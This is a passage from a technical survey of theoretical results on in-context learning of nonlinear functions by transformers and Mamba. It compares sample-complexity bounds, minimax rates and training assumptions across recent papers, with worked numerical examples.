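| Labels used | Average of label × z | Average of label × (z² − 1) | Information exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| y² | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| y³ | 324 | 0 | 1 |

The average of y_i³ x_i approaches 324b, so cubing the labels makes the simple estimate work. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve, and for this function it is 1. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that for polynomial g, the generative exponent is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise. Even functions cannot reach 1 because b and −b give identical labels.

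Large labels show why a transformation helps. Without noise, z³ − 3z exceeds 2 in absolute value only when |z| is above 2, where it has the same sign as z. A learner can therefore keep only the examples whose labels exceed 2 in absolute value, multiply each input by the sign of its label and average the results. The average points roughly along b, and its signal becomes as strong as the noise after about 4d examples.

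### What the prompt alone can reveal

A learner with no pretraining has to find b among all directions in d dimensions. The labels depend on b only through its inner products with the inputs, so the learner can't infer from them the direction of the part of b that is perpendicular to every input. With 50 examples in 100 dimensions, that part accounts for half of b's squared length on average.

Even a learner given the other half exactly would predict poorly, because its best estimate of z for a new query would have a squared correlation of about 1/2 with the true value. An estimate with squared correlation ρ² can explain at most a fraction ρ^(2k) of the variance of a degree-k Hermite term, which is about 1/8 for the degree-3 term z³ − 3z.

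The number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to d, and many methods need far more. Kernel regression, which uses fixed features, needs about d³ examples for a cubic, or a million when d = 100. Online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, needs about d^(p−1) examples when the information exponent p is above 2, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For z³ − 3z, which has p = 3, that is 10,000 examples when d = 100. Methods that transform the labels can learn any polynomial with close to d examples. For methods that work with averages over the data, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) cites a lower bound of order d^max(1, κ/2), where κ is the generative exponent. This bound is of order d for polynomials, because their κ is at most 2.

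Pretraining can teach the model which five-dimensional subspace contains b, so that it has to estimate only five numbers from the prompt.

### Finding the subspace in one step

Oko and colleagues draw b uniformly from the unit sphere in an r-dimensional subspace S, with r at most of order √d. They also draw a new polynomial g for each task, with degree at most P and no Hermite terms below degree Q, where Q is at least 2. Their model resembles that of Kim and Suzuki, with a feed-forward layer before linear attention:

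ŷ = (1/N) Σ_i y_i h(x_i)·Γ h(x_query), with h_j(x) = max(w_j·x + a_j, 0).

Training has two stages. In the first, the attention matrix Γ stays fixed, with tiny random values on its diagonal, and every neuron's weight vector w_j takes one large gradient step. Because Γ is tiny, the prediction is close to zero, so the gradient depends almost entirely on the correlation between the labels and the neuron's output.

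For a task with direction b, this correlation is proportional to (b·w_j)^Q, to leading order. It enters once through the examples in the prompt and once through the query, so the step moves w_j along the gradient of the average of (b·w_j)^(2Q) over tasks. Up to a constant, that gradient is the average of

(b·w_j)^(2Q−1) b.

Every b lies in S, so the average does too. Weight decay cancels the original random weights, and after the step each w_j lies almost entirely in S. Oko and colleagues exclude linear terms because the gradient would otherwise capture a single direction instead of the whole subspace.

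The signal is very weak. In 100 dimensions, b·w_j is typically about 0.1 for a random unit vector w_j, so for Q = 3 the factor (b·w_j)^5 is about 0.00001. Training needs enough data to average out noise much larger than this, so the amount of data needed grows as a power of d, with an exponent that increases with Q.

In the second stage, the procedure draws new offsets a_j and new prompts, freezes the neurons and finds the Γ that minimises the regularised training loss. This problem is convex because the prediction is linear in Γ. The tasks are now combinations of a limited number of polynomials in r coordinates (35 in the example at the start of the section). With a suitable Γ, the transformer estimates each polynomial's coefficient by averaging the product of the polynomial and the label over the prompt, then uses these coefficients to weight and sum the polynomials at the query.

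Up to logarithmic factors, the first stage needs d^(Q+1) r^Q tasks and d^(2Q+1) r examples in total. The mean absolute error then exceeds the noise level by at most about

√( r^(3P)/m + r^(4P) (1/T_2 + 1/N_2 + 1/N) ),

where m is the number of neurons, T_2 and N_2 are the number of tasks and the prompt length in the second stage, and N is the length of the test prompt.

The main result is that this expression does not depend on d, but the power of r is large. For r = 5 and cubic functions, r^(4P) is 5¹², or 244 million. Counted the same way, a million examples would be enough for kernel regression on the prompt alone at d = 100. The theorem allows r up to √d, but it requires fewer examples than kernel regression only if r is below about d^(1/4). Any learner without pretraining needs at least d examples, and the theorem's requirement is lower than that only if r is below d^(1/(4P)). For r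 = 5 and cubic functions, this means more than 244 million input dimensions.

Part of this requirement comes from the proof. For an attention matrix that Oko and colleagues construct by hand, the corresponding term is r^(2P)/N, which requires about 16,000 examples. The larger power appears when they transfer the guarantee from this matrix to the one learned in training.

The experiments used a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained on polynomials of degree 4 with Q = 2. With r = 8, changing d from 16 to 32 or 64 hardly affected the model's accuracy at any prompt length. With d fixed, larger r required longer prompts. On a related task with r = 8, the model beat kernel regression and a two-layer network trained on the prompt alone.

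### Learning the direction at inference time

The model trained by Oko and colleagues still estimates every coefficient of a fixed list of polynomials, much as kernel regression would in r dimensions. Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* that softmax attention can instead find the direction b from the prompt, which takes fewer examples.

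They put the feed-forward layer after attention and let each example's label contribute to its match with the query. The attention output is

Σ_i y_i exp(y_i/ρ) exp(x_i·Γx_query/ρ) / Σ_i exp(y_i/ρ) exp(x_i·Γx_query/ρ),

where ρ is a fixed temperature. The exponential supplies the label transformation. Expanding the factor y exp(y/ρ) gives y + y²/ρ + y³/(2ρ²) and further terms. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, the first term has no correlation with z, but the cubed one does. The analysis clips large labels, since the exponential of a cubic has no finite average under a Gaussian.

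Pretraining again starts with a single gradient step, this time on Γ. The step makes Γ approximately a multiple of the average of bbᵀ over tasks, which ignores every direction outside the subspace. The attention output is then approximately

C_a + C_b (b·x_query/√r)^κ,

where C_a and C_b are constants and κ is the generative exponent. For z³ − 3z, the output is a shifted and scaled version of b·x_query. Ridge regression on the feed-forward layer's output weights then teaches that layer to turn this number into g(b·x_query). For an even polynomial, attention supplies (b·x_query)², which is enough because g depends only on z².

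The number of pretraining tasks still grows as a power of d set by the information exponent, but the test prompt needs only about r^(3κ/2) examples, regardless of the polynomial's degree. For r = 5, that is about 11 examples if κ = 1 and 125 if κ = 2.

Nishikawa and colleagues also trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on z³ − 3z with Adam, a standard optimiser. The prompt length the model needed for a given error grew roughly as d^1.13 to d^1.16, well below the d³ for kernel methods and the d^1.5 for methods that don't transform the labels.

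Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, point out two limitations of this guarantee. The function g has to be the same in every task, because only pretraining adjusts the layer that computes it. The attention output also contains powers of b·x_query higher than κ, which leave an error that more examples don't remove. The error is guaranteed to become small as d grows, but not as the prompt gets longer at a fixed d.

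### Updating the weights on the test prompt

Kuwataka and Suzuki address both limitations by training the model further on each test prompt. This is no longer in-context learning in the strict sense, since the weights change. They start from the same pretrained attention matrix Γ and add a matrix uuᵀ, where u is a vector that should end up equal to b. They split the prompt's examples into four groups and use them in three stages:

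- One gradient step on u uses the pretrained model's own attention output as its target, on newly generated inputs. This output behaves like (b·x)^κ, so its signal depends on the generative exponent. With the raw labels as targets, the signal would depend on the information exponent and be much weaker.
- Stochastic gradient descent on the labels then brings u close to b.
- Ridge regression on the last group of examples fits the feed-forward layer to the new g.

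The final model applies the fitted feed-forward layer to u·x_query and no longer uses attention. The first stage needs about r^(κ+2) examples, or 125 for r = 5 and κ = 1. With N_3 examples for stochastic gradient descent and N_4 for the regression, the remaining error above the noise level is of order

√(r^1.5/N_3) + 1/√N_4 + 1/√m.

Ignoring constants, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 1,100 examples, and reducing the second to 0.1 takes about 100. The theorem requires d to be large and all sample sizes to be at most polynomial in d, so it doesn't strictly cover the case where the number of examples grows without bound at a fixed d.

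In one of Kuwataka and Suzuki's experiments, where the test functions came from the same distribution as the training functions, a two-layer GPT-2 model adapted to the varying g without any parameter updates, and further training on the prompt added little. They suggest that GPT-2 adapts because it has feed-forward layers before attention, like the model of Oko and colleagues. The need for a fixed g therefore seems to come from the theorem's single-layer architecture rather than from in-context learning itself.

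Further training helped much more in a second experiment, where the coefficient of He_3 was fixed during pretraining but varied at test time. The updated model was significantly more accurate than in-context learning alone, and it kept improving as the prompt got longer.

### A model without attention

Mamba is a sequence model that reads the prompt one token at a time and updates a hidden state, with gates that control how much each token contributes. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) proves that a one-layer Mamba followed by a feed-forward layer can also extract b from the prompt. In the paper's simplified model, the gate for example i is approximately the sigmoid of the sum of y_i/ρ and a large negative constant. Each example enters the state multiplied by its gate, so the gate transforms the label as the exponential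 does in softmax attention.

Training again takes one gradient step on the Mamba layer and then fits the feed-forward layer by ridge regression. The setting is easier in one respect, because the subspace must be spanned by r of the original coordinates. The model also receives all products of two coordinates as inputs, for a total of 5,151 features when d = 100, and the gradient step only has to adjust one weight per feature.

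The amount of pretraining Mamba needs scales with a power of d that does not depend on the information exponent. In the Mamba proof, the ReLU neurons after the sequence layer are active for some queries and inactive for others. This multiplies the query's label in the gradient by an on-off factor, which lowers the label's information exponent. The softmax proof has no such factor, so the label enters the gradient untransformed.

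The table below compares the four guarantees for g(z) = z³ − 3z, with Q = P = 3, κ = 1, d = 100 and r = 5. The numbers omit constant and logarithmic factors, and the pretraining columns cover only the gradient step that finds the subspace. The pretraining entries for Nishikawa and colleagues are based on the requirement that Kuwataka and Suzuki give for the same step.

| | g across tasks | Pretraining tasks | Examples per pretraining prompt | Examples in test prompt |
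|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oko and colleagues | varies | d^(Q+1) r^Q = 12.5 billion | 40,000 | r^(4P) = 244 million |
| Nishikawa and colleagues | fixed | r² d^(Q+2) = 250 billion | 250 billion | r^(3κ/2) = 11 |
| Kuwataka and Suzuki | varies | r² d^(Q+2) = 250 billion | 250 billion | r^(κ+2) = 125, plus more for accuracy |
| Oh and colleagues | fixed | r^(3κ) d^6 = 125 trillion | r^(6κ) d^16 = 1.6 × 10³⁶ | r^(3κ) = 125 |

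All these amounts are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the methods could rank differently in practice. The usual summaries of these bounds also leave out a lot of detail. Oh and colleagues summarise the pretraining their method needs as d^Θ(κ), compared with d^Θ(Q) for the two transformer results they discuss. But their bound on the number of tasks grows more slowly with d than Kuwataka and Suzuki's only if Q is at least 5, and their bound on the length of pretraining prompts does so only if Q is at least 15.

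Their experiments are much more encouraging than these numbers. With d = 32, r = 8 and pretraining prompts of only 64 examples, a 12-layer Mamba and a six-layer GPT-2 model were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than kernel regression that used only the eight relevant coordinates. With pretraining prompts of 16 examples, the GPT-2 model became much less accurate, but Mamba's accuracy hardly changed.

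### Fixed features or a learned readout

The results above don't show how the error falls as the prompt gets longer. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) shows this for two simpler models with linear attention. One computes fixed polynomial features before attention. The other applies attention to the raw inputs and then passes the output through a learned function of one variable, the readout. The function g is the same in every task, but the direction b can point anywhere in d dimensions, so the models can't rely on b lying in a smaller subspace.

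With fixed features, the model needs about d^k examples to learn the degree-k part of g, because there are about d^k/k! features of that degree, each with its own coefficient. The error therefore falls in stages. With a learned readout, the model only has to estimate b·x_query, and the readout supplies all of g at once, so the error falls in a single transition when the prompt length N is of order d.

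The formula for the second model follows from the rule about correlations used earlier. Write c_k² for the share of g's variance in degree k. With αd examples and no label noise, the attention output has a squared correlation of

s = αc_1²/(1 + αc_1²)

with b·x_query. The readout can then explain a share s^k of the degree-k part, which leaves an error of 1 − Σ_k c_k² s^k. The next table evaluates the formulas at d = 100 for a quadratic g with three-quarters of its variance in degree 1 and a quarter in degree 2, which is also the function in the paper's experiments. Training and test prompts have the same length.

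| Examples in prompt | Error with fixed features | Error with a learned readout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.043 | 0.0017 |

With fixed features, most of the error at 1,000 examples comes from the quadratic part, which has 5,049 features of its own.

Gu and colleagues prove these formulas in the limit where the number of pretraining prompts goes to infinity first, and then the number of tasks. Their results for finite numbers rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers but is not rigorous, and on the assumption that certain quantities behave like Gaussians with the same covariances. These results predict that the attention weights settle once there are many more pretraining prompts than weights. At d = 100, the learned readout has 10,000 weights, while fixed features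 up to degree 2 have about 26.5 million.

The simulations mostly agree with the predictions. With d = 32, only 24 training tasks and 36,864 prompts, the error on new tasks was 0.42 with a learned readout and 0.68 with fixed features. With 1.2 million prompts, the fixed-feature model became slightly better on the training tasks (0.037 compared with 0.046) but was still much worse on new ones.

The single transition requires g to have a linear part. If c_1 = 0, then s = 0 and the error stays at 1 for any prompt length of order d. This rules out functions like z³ − 3z, which Oko and colleagues can handle and for which Nishikawa and colleagues use softmax to transform the labels.

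The theorem also assumes exact minimisation in two stages, first over the attention weights and then over the readout. This assumption is mild for the attention weights, because the first stage uses the identity as the readout and the loss is convex, so gradient descent would find the minimum. In the second stage, the readout is the best possible function of one variable, fitted to unlimited data. The proof does not cover training the attention weights and the readout together.

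### How artificial is the training?

The guarantees for z³ − 3z come from training procedures unlike those used in practice. These procedures train the features and the layer that uses them in separate stages, which avoids the interaction between the two that also made Kim and Suzuki's model hard to analyse. The proofs show that gradients contain enough information to find the subspace, but not that ordinary joint training would find it.

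The single gradient step also uses extreme values. In the theorem of Oko and colleagues, with Q = P = 3, d = 100, r = 5 and the two million neurons required by its error bound, the initial attention weights are about 10⁻¹⁶ and the step size is about 10²¹, ignoring logarithms. The small weights partly offset the large step size because they make the gradient small. But a second step of that size would start from completely different weights, and the analysis does not cover its effect.

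The amount of training needed could be different with small steps. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) notes that the classical rates based on the information exponent assume a small learning rate and stochastic gradient descent that keeps the weights on a sphere. Bounds based on the generative exponent are more robust to changes in the algorithm. The amount of pretraining therefore depends on Q partly because of the chosen algorithm, and Oko and colleagues conjecture that a different procedure would need less data.

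Using fresh data at each stage simplifies the proofs because the new prompts are independent of the weights learned from earlier ones. This assumption probably leads to overestimates of how much training is needed. In ordinary single-index learning, reusing examples lets gradient descent implicitly transform the labels, which can replace the information exponent with the generative exponent. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) also finds that training repeatedly on the same data helps. None of the guarantees for in-context learning covers such reuse during pretraining.

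The exponents depend on the assumption that inputs are standard Gaussian. If the inputs are 10% larger, so that z has a standard deviation of 1.1, then z³ − 3z has a correlation of about 0.21 with z. Its information exponent drops from 3 to 1, and averaging y_i x_i is enough to find b. High information exponents therefore require an exact cancellation between g and the input distribution, which would rarely occur in real data. Functions with a linear part are more typical, but the theorem of Oko and colleagues covers them only if a preprocessing step first removes that part from the labels.

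## What can be proved if training is assumed to find the best weights?

Theorists who assume that training finds the best weights can analyse deep transformers, general smooth functions, noisy labels and finite numbers of prompts all at once. Their results describe what gradient descent would achieve if it found those weights, so they also show how much remains to be proved about training.

### Gradient descent in a space of functions

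A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, for example by exp(−(x − x′)²/2). It also defines a space of functions made by adding up bumps K(x_i, x) centred on chosen points x_i. Gradient descent can work directly on such a function. For the squared error on the prompt's examples, one step with step size r is

f_new(x) = f(x) + r Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x_i, x).

Each step adds a bump at every example, with a height proportional to the error that remains there.

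*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) proves that one attention layer can perform this step exactly. The layer uses K(x_i, x_j) in place of softmax weights, its key and query matrices are the identity, and its value matrix acts only on the labels. The label row of the prompt then holds the remaining errors. Each layer subtracts r times a kernel-weighted sum of these errors from every entry in the row. The query's entry starts at zero and ends as the negative of the prediction.

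For example, let the prompt contain x = 0 with label 1 and x = 1 with label 0, and let the query be 0.5. With the kernel above and r = 0.5, the layers produce these values:

| Layers | Remaining error at x = 0 | Remaining error at x = 1 | Prediction at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.55 |

The first layer only adds up labels weighted by similarity. This raises the predicted function at x = 1, where it should be zero, and later layers correct the error.

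If the tasks are random functions from a Gaussian process with covariance K, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of layers grows. In experiments with three layers, the most accurate model was usually the one whose attention used the kernel that had generated the labels. The exception was softmax attention, which was more accurate than exponential attention on labels from the exponential kernel when prompts had at least six examples. With six examples, exponential attention became the more accurate of the two once the models had five layers.

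### Why a stationary point is not convergence

Cheng and colleagues also analyse the training loss around these weights. They assume the inputs have no preferred direction, and consider models in which each layer's key and query matrices are multiples of the identity, bI and cI, and the value matrix acts only on the labels. They prove that the gradient of the loss becomes arbitrarily small somewhere in this family, and summarise this by calling functional gradient descent a stationary point.

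The proof uses rotational symmetry to show that gradient flow stays in the family if it starts there. The loss keeps falling along the flow but cannot drop below zero, so the gradient's norm cannot stay above any fixed positive value. The same argument works for any smooth loss with a lower bound. It doesn't show where the weights go, whether they converge, or whether the resulting predictions are accurate.

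The family contains a useless stationary point, which is enough to satisfy the theorem. If b = c = 0 in every layer, all match scores are zero and the attention weights do not depend on the inputs. Changing either the query or the key matrix has no effect while the other is zero, so both gradients are zero. With softmax, the best model of this kind outputs a multiple of the average label.

The experiments are more encouraging. In three-layer models trained on prompts of 30 examples, the product of the key and query matrices approached a multiple of the identity in most runs. In a few runs it levelled off at a relative distance of about 0.2 from such a multiple, and Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether optimisation was slow or had reached a different stationary point. They leave convergence as an open problem.

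### The best possible rate for smooth functions

Statisticians have a standard benchmark for learning a function from noisy examples. Roughly speaking, a function has smoothness s if it has s well-behaved derivatives, and s need not be a whole number. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case squared error that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. For functions of smoothness s in d dimensions and N examples, it is

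N^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The exponent comes from balancing two errors that depend on the width h of a window around the query. Fitting a suitable polynomial inside the window leaves a squared error of about h^(2s) because the function is not exactly a polynomial. The window contains about Nh^d examples, so noise adds about 1/(Nh^d). The two errors are equal when h = N^(−1/(2s+d)).

With s = 2, d = 4 and N = 10,000, the best window is about 0.32 wide and contains about 100 examples, giving an error of about 0.01. In 20 dimensions, the same error would require 10¹² examples.

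### A deep network before one attention layer

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, prove that a transformer can reach this rate in context. Their model resembles the one that Kim and Suzuki analysed in the mean-field limit, but its feature network is deep and finite. A ReLU network turns each input into m features, and a linear attention layer with an m × m matrix combines them. Each task is a random sum of spline wavelets, which are local bumps at progressively finer scales. The coefficients are independent and shrink as the scale gets finer.

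With B training prompts, the expected error is at most of order

m^(−2s/d) + m log(m)/N + m² log(m)/B.

The first term is the error from using only m features. The second comes from estimating m coefficients from the prompt, and the third from learning the m² entries of the attention matrix during pretraining. For s = 2, d = 4 and N = 10,000, the best choice is m = 100. The first two terms are then about 0.01 each, ignoring logarithms, and the third is equally small with B = 1,000,000 training prompts. In general, B has to grow as N^((2s+2d)/(2s+d)) to keep the third term as small as the other two.

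This bound applies to the empirical risk minimiser, and Kim and colleagues say they don't study whether training finds it. Their proof requires the chosen class to contain a good network and to be small enough that a low training loss carries over to new prompts.

High dimensions are less of a problem if the functions vary quickly along only a few coordinates. Kim and colleagues show that the rate is then N^(−2s̃/(2s̃+1)), where s̃ combines the smoothness s_i along each coordinate through 1/s̃ = Σ_i 1/s_i. Suppose a function of 20 inputs has smoothness 1 in two coordinates and 100 in the rest. With 10,000 examples, the rate is about 0.012, compared with 0.43 if the smoothness were 1 in every coordinate.

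Pretraining can also give a better rate than a learner could guarantee without it. Suppose d = 4 and the shared features are rougher than splines, with smoothness s_0 = 1, while the coefficients still shrink as they would for s = 2. A learner that doesn't know the features can guarantee only N^(−1/3), or about 0.046 for N = 10,000. The pretrained model still reaches 0.01, but the bound guarantees this only with N⁴ = 10¹⁶ training prompts. Kim and colleagues' lower bound, which applies to any method that learns from earlier tasks, rules out this accuracy only below about 100 tasks, so the true requirement could lie anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁶.

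They also note a limitation for functions whose roughness is concentrated in a few places. A fixed list of features works worse for these functions than a list chosen to suit each one, and they conclude that in-context learning cannot reach the minimax rate because the weights don't change at test time. But the lower bound they cite covers only predictions from a fixed list of features. A transformer with fixed weights can still compute different features for different prompts, as the softmax model of Nishikawa and colleagues does when it extracts a direction from the labels.

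### Fewer weights and fewer training prompts

Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, reach the same rate with a network whose size grows only as log N. Their transformer doesn't store a list of features for the whole input space. Instead, it fits a polynomial to the examples near the query:

- Three blocks, each made up of linear attention and a feed-forward layer, subtract the query from every input and compute weights that fall to zero with distance.
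- About log N blocks multiply these quantities together to produce the weighted polynomial terms.
- About log N further blocks run gradient descent on the weighted squared error. The constant term of the fitted polynomial is the prediction.

This small number of steps is enough because the weighted squared error is very likely strongly convex, and when it is, each step shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor.

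A smaller network needs less training data. The number of training prompts must be at least of order N^(2s/(2s+d)) log³N. The next table compares the two results for s = 2, d = 4 and N = 10,000, ignoring constant factors but keeping logarithms.

| | Growth of required training prompts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | N^((2s+2d)/(2s+d)) log N | 9.2 million |
| Ching and colleagues | N^(2s/(2s+d)) log³N | 78,000 |

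The saving in weights is less clear at this prompt length. Ching and colleagues' formulas give about 139,000 weights per block for s = 2 and d = 4, and the number of blocks is an unspecified multiple of log N. Kim and colleagues' attention matrix has 10,000 entries, but their model also includes feature networks whose size they give only up to a constant.

Ching and colleagues assume an empirical risk minimiser too, which they point out is usually intractable to compute. But their theorem also holds for any weights whose training loss is within order N^(−2s/(2s+d)) of the minimum. In this example, a theorem about training would therefore only have to show that training brings the loss within about 0.01 of the minimum. The network has many layers, though, and individual weights may be as large as a multiple of N², which is 100 million here.

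Ordinary training worked well in their simulation. They trained a 12-block transformer with AdamW on 32 million prompts built from random smooth functions of three inputs. On new functions with 15 to 35 examples, it was more accurate than a local cubic fit tuned by cross-validation. The cubic has 20 coefficients, so it is a weak baseline for such short prompts, and the transformer had also learned what the random functions typically look like.

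### Building features with attention alone

In the two constructions above, feed-forward layers approximate nonlinear terms. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention can compute polynomial and spline features exactly if ReLU replaces softmax. The attention score between two tokens is a product of their entries, so a token's score with itself can supply x². Positional encodings make the scores of all other pairs negative, and ReLU sets these to zero. Softmax could not do this exactly because its weights are never zero.

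Further layers multiply these results to get higher powers, so polynomials of degree k need only about log k blocks. For piecewise linear splines, the features are shifted and rescaled copies of the tent-shaped function

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

and a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers is enough. One layer builds the features, and a linear attention layer estimates their coefficients.

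Hsu and colleagues prove an error bound for inputs that are single numbers and labels without noise. For polynomials of a fixed degree, it is of order

1/N + √(N log(N²B)/B).

If the functions are only within δ of such polynomials, an error of order δ² remains. This bound again assumes the empirical risk minimiser.

Even with exact features, the predictions have an error of order 1/N, because the linear attention layer in the construction corrects for the average correlations among the features instead of those in the particular prompt. Least squares would make no error after five noiseless examples, which are enough to determine a polynomial of degree 4.

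The second term grows with N because each ReLU head isolates one pair of tokens, so the number of heads has to grow with the prompt length. For N = 100, reducing this term to 1/N takes about a million training prompts, ignoring the logarithm. In experiments with polynomials of degree 4, the error fell roughly as 1/B, faster than the bound's 1/√B, and models with four heads at every prompt length scaled similarly. The growing number of heads therefore seems to be needed only for the proof.

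Universal approximation results widen the range of features a transformer can use. Hsu and colleagues adapt a construction that Havrilla and Liao developed for transformers that learn a single function, and outline how a transformer of constant depth could approximate any feature with a given degree of smoothness. These features are no longer exact, and their errors carry over to the prediction.

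### Structure in the inputs and in the tasks

Two papers from September 2026 ask how much better the rates become when the data have hidden structure. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, assume that the inputs lie close to several curved surfaces with different dimensions. If surface k has dimension d_k and holds a share p_k of the inputs, and the functions have smoothness s_k on it, the minimax rate is

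Σ_k p_k (N p_k)^(−2s_k/(2s_k+d_k)).

Suppose half of the inputs in a 20-dimensional space lie near a curve and the other half near a four-dimensional surface, with s = 2 on both. With 10,000 examples, this rate gives about 0.008, compared with 0.22 for inputs that fill the space.

Seo and Kim prove that a softmax transformer can reach this rate with a depth that grows as log N and a width that grows as a power of N. That power can be very large, because the construction stores a grid of candidate shapes for the surface near the query and compares them all with the data. For a surface in three-dimensional space and s = 2, their bound on the size of the grid is of order N²³, or 10⁹² candidates for N = 10,000. The stored weights also depend on the dimension and smoothness of each surface, which the model would have to learn in training.

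Their error bound includes a separate term for imperfect training, equal to the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest one possible. A training theorem would have to supply the missing step, a bound on that gap.

In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) consider structure in the tasks instead. They assume that a limited number of "anchor" functions can represent the whole task family to a given accuracy, and that this number grows as a power of the accuracy, with the dimension of the family as the exponent. Their transformer uses softmax attention to find the anchors that agree with the prompt, then averages their values at the query.

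With enough pretraining, the error of the empirical risk minimiser is of order log(N)/N^(1/3), regardless of the dimension of the inputs or the task family. For Lipschitz functions, N^(−1/3) improves on the minimax rate for noisy labels only when the inputs have more than four dimensions, even though Shi and colleagues assume noiseless labels. The logarithm also matters, since at N = 1,000 it raises the expression from 0.1 to 0.69.

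Pretraining needs the large amount of data that the prompt does not. For a two-dimensional family of Lipschitz functions on five-dimensional inputs, reducing the pretraining part of the error to 0.1 takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ training prompts of 1,000 examples each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A small experiment gives a much more favourable picture. Shi and colleagues trained one transformer on all quadratic functions of five inputs, which have 21 coefficients, and another on a hidden two-dimensional family of them. They tested both on the hidden family, along with ridge regression on all 21 terms:

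| Examples in prompt | Trained on all quadratics | Trained on the hidden family | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

Knowing the family clearly helps. But two noiseless labels are generally enough to identify a function in a two-dimensional family, so the lowest possible error is zero in every row. The error that remains after 20 examples therefore comes from the architecture or the training.

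### Smooth functions with and without the assumption

For smooth functions of continuous inputs, the two kinds of theorem currently compare as follows:

| | If training finds near-optimal weights | What gradient-based training provably finds |
|---|---|---|
| General smooth functions | The minimax rate (Kim and colleagues, Ching and colleagues) | Weights that retrieve the nearest label (Li, Cao and colleagues, Wu and Cao) |
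| Noisy labels | Error tends to zero with longer prompts | The same for polynomials of one direction in a shared subspace (Oko and colleagues), but not for nearest-label retrieval |
| Shared nonlinear features | Finite networks, prompts and training sets | Convergence late in training, with infinite width and prompt length (Kim and Suzuki) |
| Attention layers | One, or about log N | One, sometimes applied repeatedly |

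The gap is widest for general smooth functions with noisy labels. A model that copies the nearest label also copies its noise, so its squared error never falls below the noise variance. The minimax rate, however, tends to zero. Ching and colleagues list a minimax theory for transformers trained by gradient descent as future work.

A proof that gradient descent finds the best window for softmax attention would close part of this gap, but the trained layer might still not reach the optimal rate. Collins and colleagues' error bound for the best single softmax layer falls as N^(−1/(d+2)), slower than the minimax rate of N^(−2/(d+2)) for Lipschitz functions.

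Assuming that training succeeds is often reasonable in small experiments, such as the simulation by Ching and colleagues, but not always. The transformer trained by Garg and colleagues learned 50-dimensional linear functions within its training budget only with a curriculum. A theorem about the empirical risk minimiser would give the same guarantee with or without the curriculum.

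## What happens when test prompts differ from training prompts?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts. Suppose a model trains on functions f(x) = a + bx, with a, b and all inputs drawn between −1 and 1. A test prompt could then contain:

- a new function from the same distribution, such as a = 0.31 and b = −0.74
- a function from another distribution, such as a = 5 and b = 8
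- new inputs, such as x between 2 and 3.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) calls a change in the functions a "task-function shift" and a change in the inputs a "covariate shift."

A typical convergence theorem shows that the average loss over the training distribution becomes small, so it covers new functions only if they are drawn from that distribution. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) notes that theoretical work on in-context learning often assumes that test functions come from the training distribution. Some guarantees are broader, however. The lookup guarantees extend to any function of similar size on the same list of inputs, and the nearest-neighbour guarantees extend to other distributions of inputs on the sphere.

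New inputs can cause trouble even for lookup. For linear tasks on orthonormal vectors, Deng and colleagues calculate the error of the trained layer on a different orthonormal list. For example, let the training inputs be the three coordinate axes and the test inputs

u_1 = (1, 1, 1)/√3, u_2 = (1, −1, 0)/√2, u_3 = (1, 1, −2)/√6.

Both lists span the same space. By the formula, the layer recognises u_2 and u_3 exactly as well as it recognised the training inputs. But for the query u_1, every match is zero, so the layer predicts the average label. The vector u_1 points along the average of the training inputs. During training, that direction contributed the same amount to every match. Adding a constant to all matches doesn't change the softmax output, so gradient descent learned nothing about that direction.

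### Parity functions

A model may also fail on new functions from the same distribution if training never succeeds. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on functions of random bits. The models learned conjunctions, such as "bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0", with 100% accuracy, but failed on parities, which output 1 when an odd number of hidden bits are 1.

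The smallest parity task had two hidden bits out of ten, which gives only 45 possible functions. With 140 points per prompt, the transformer predicted the last label correctly 53.7% of the time, while always predicting the same label was correct 50.6% of the time. A feed-forward network trained on as many examples of a single function reached 100%. With three hidden bits out of 20, both models performed at chance.

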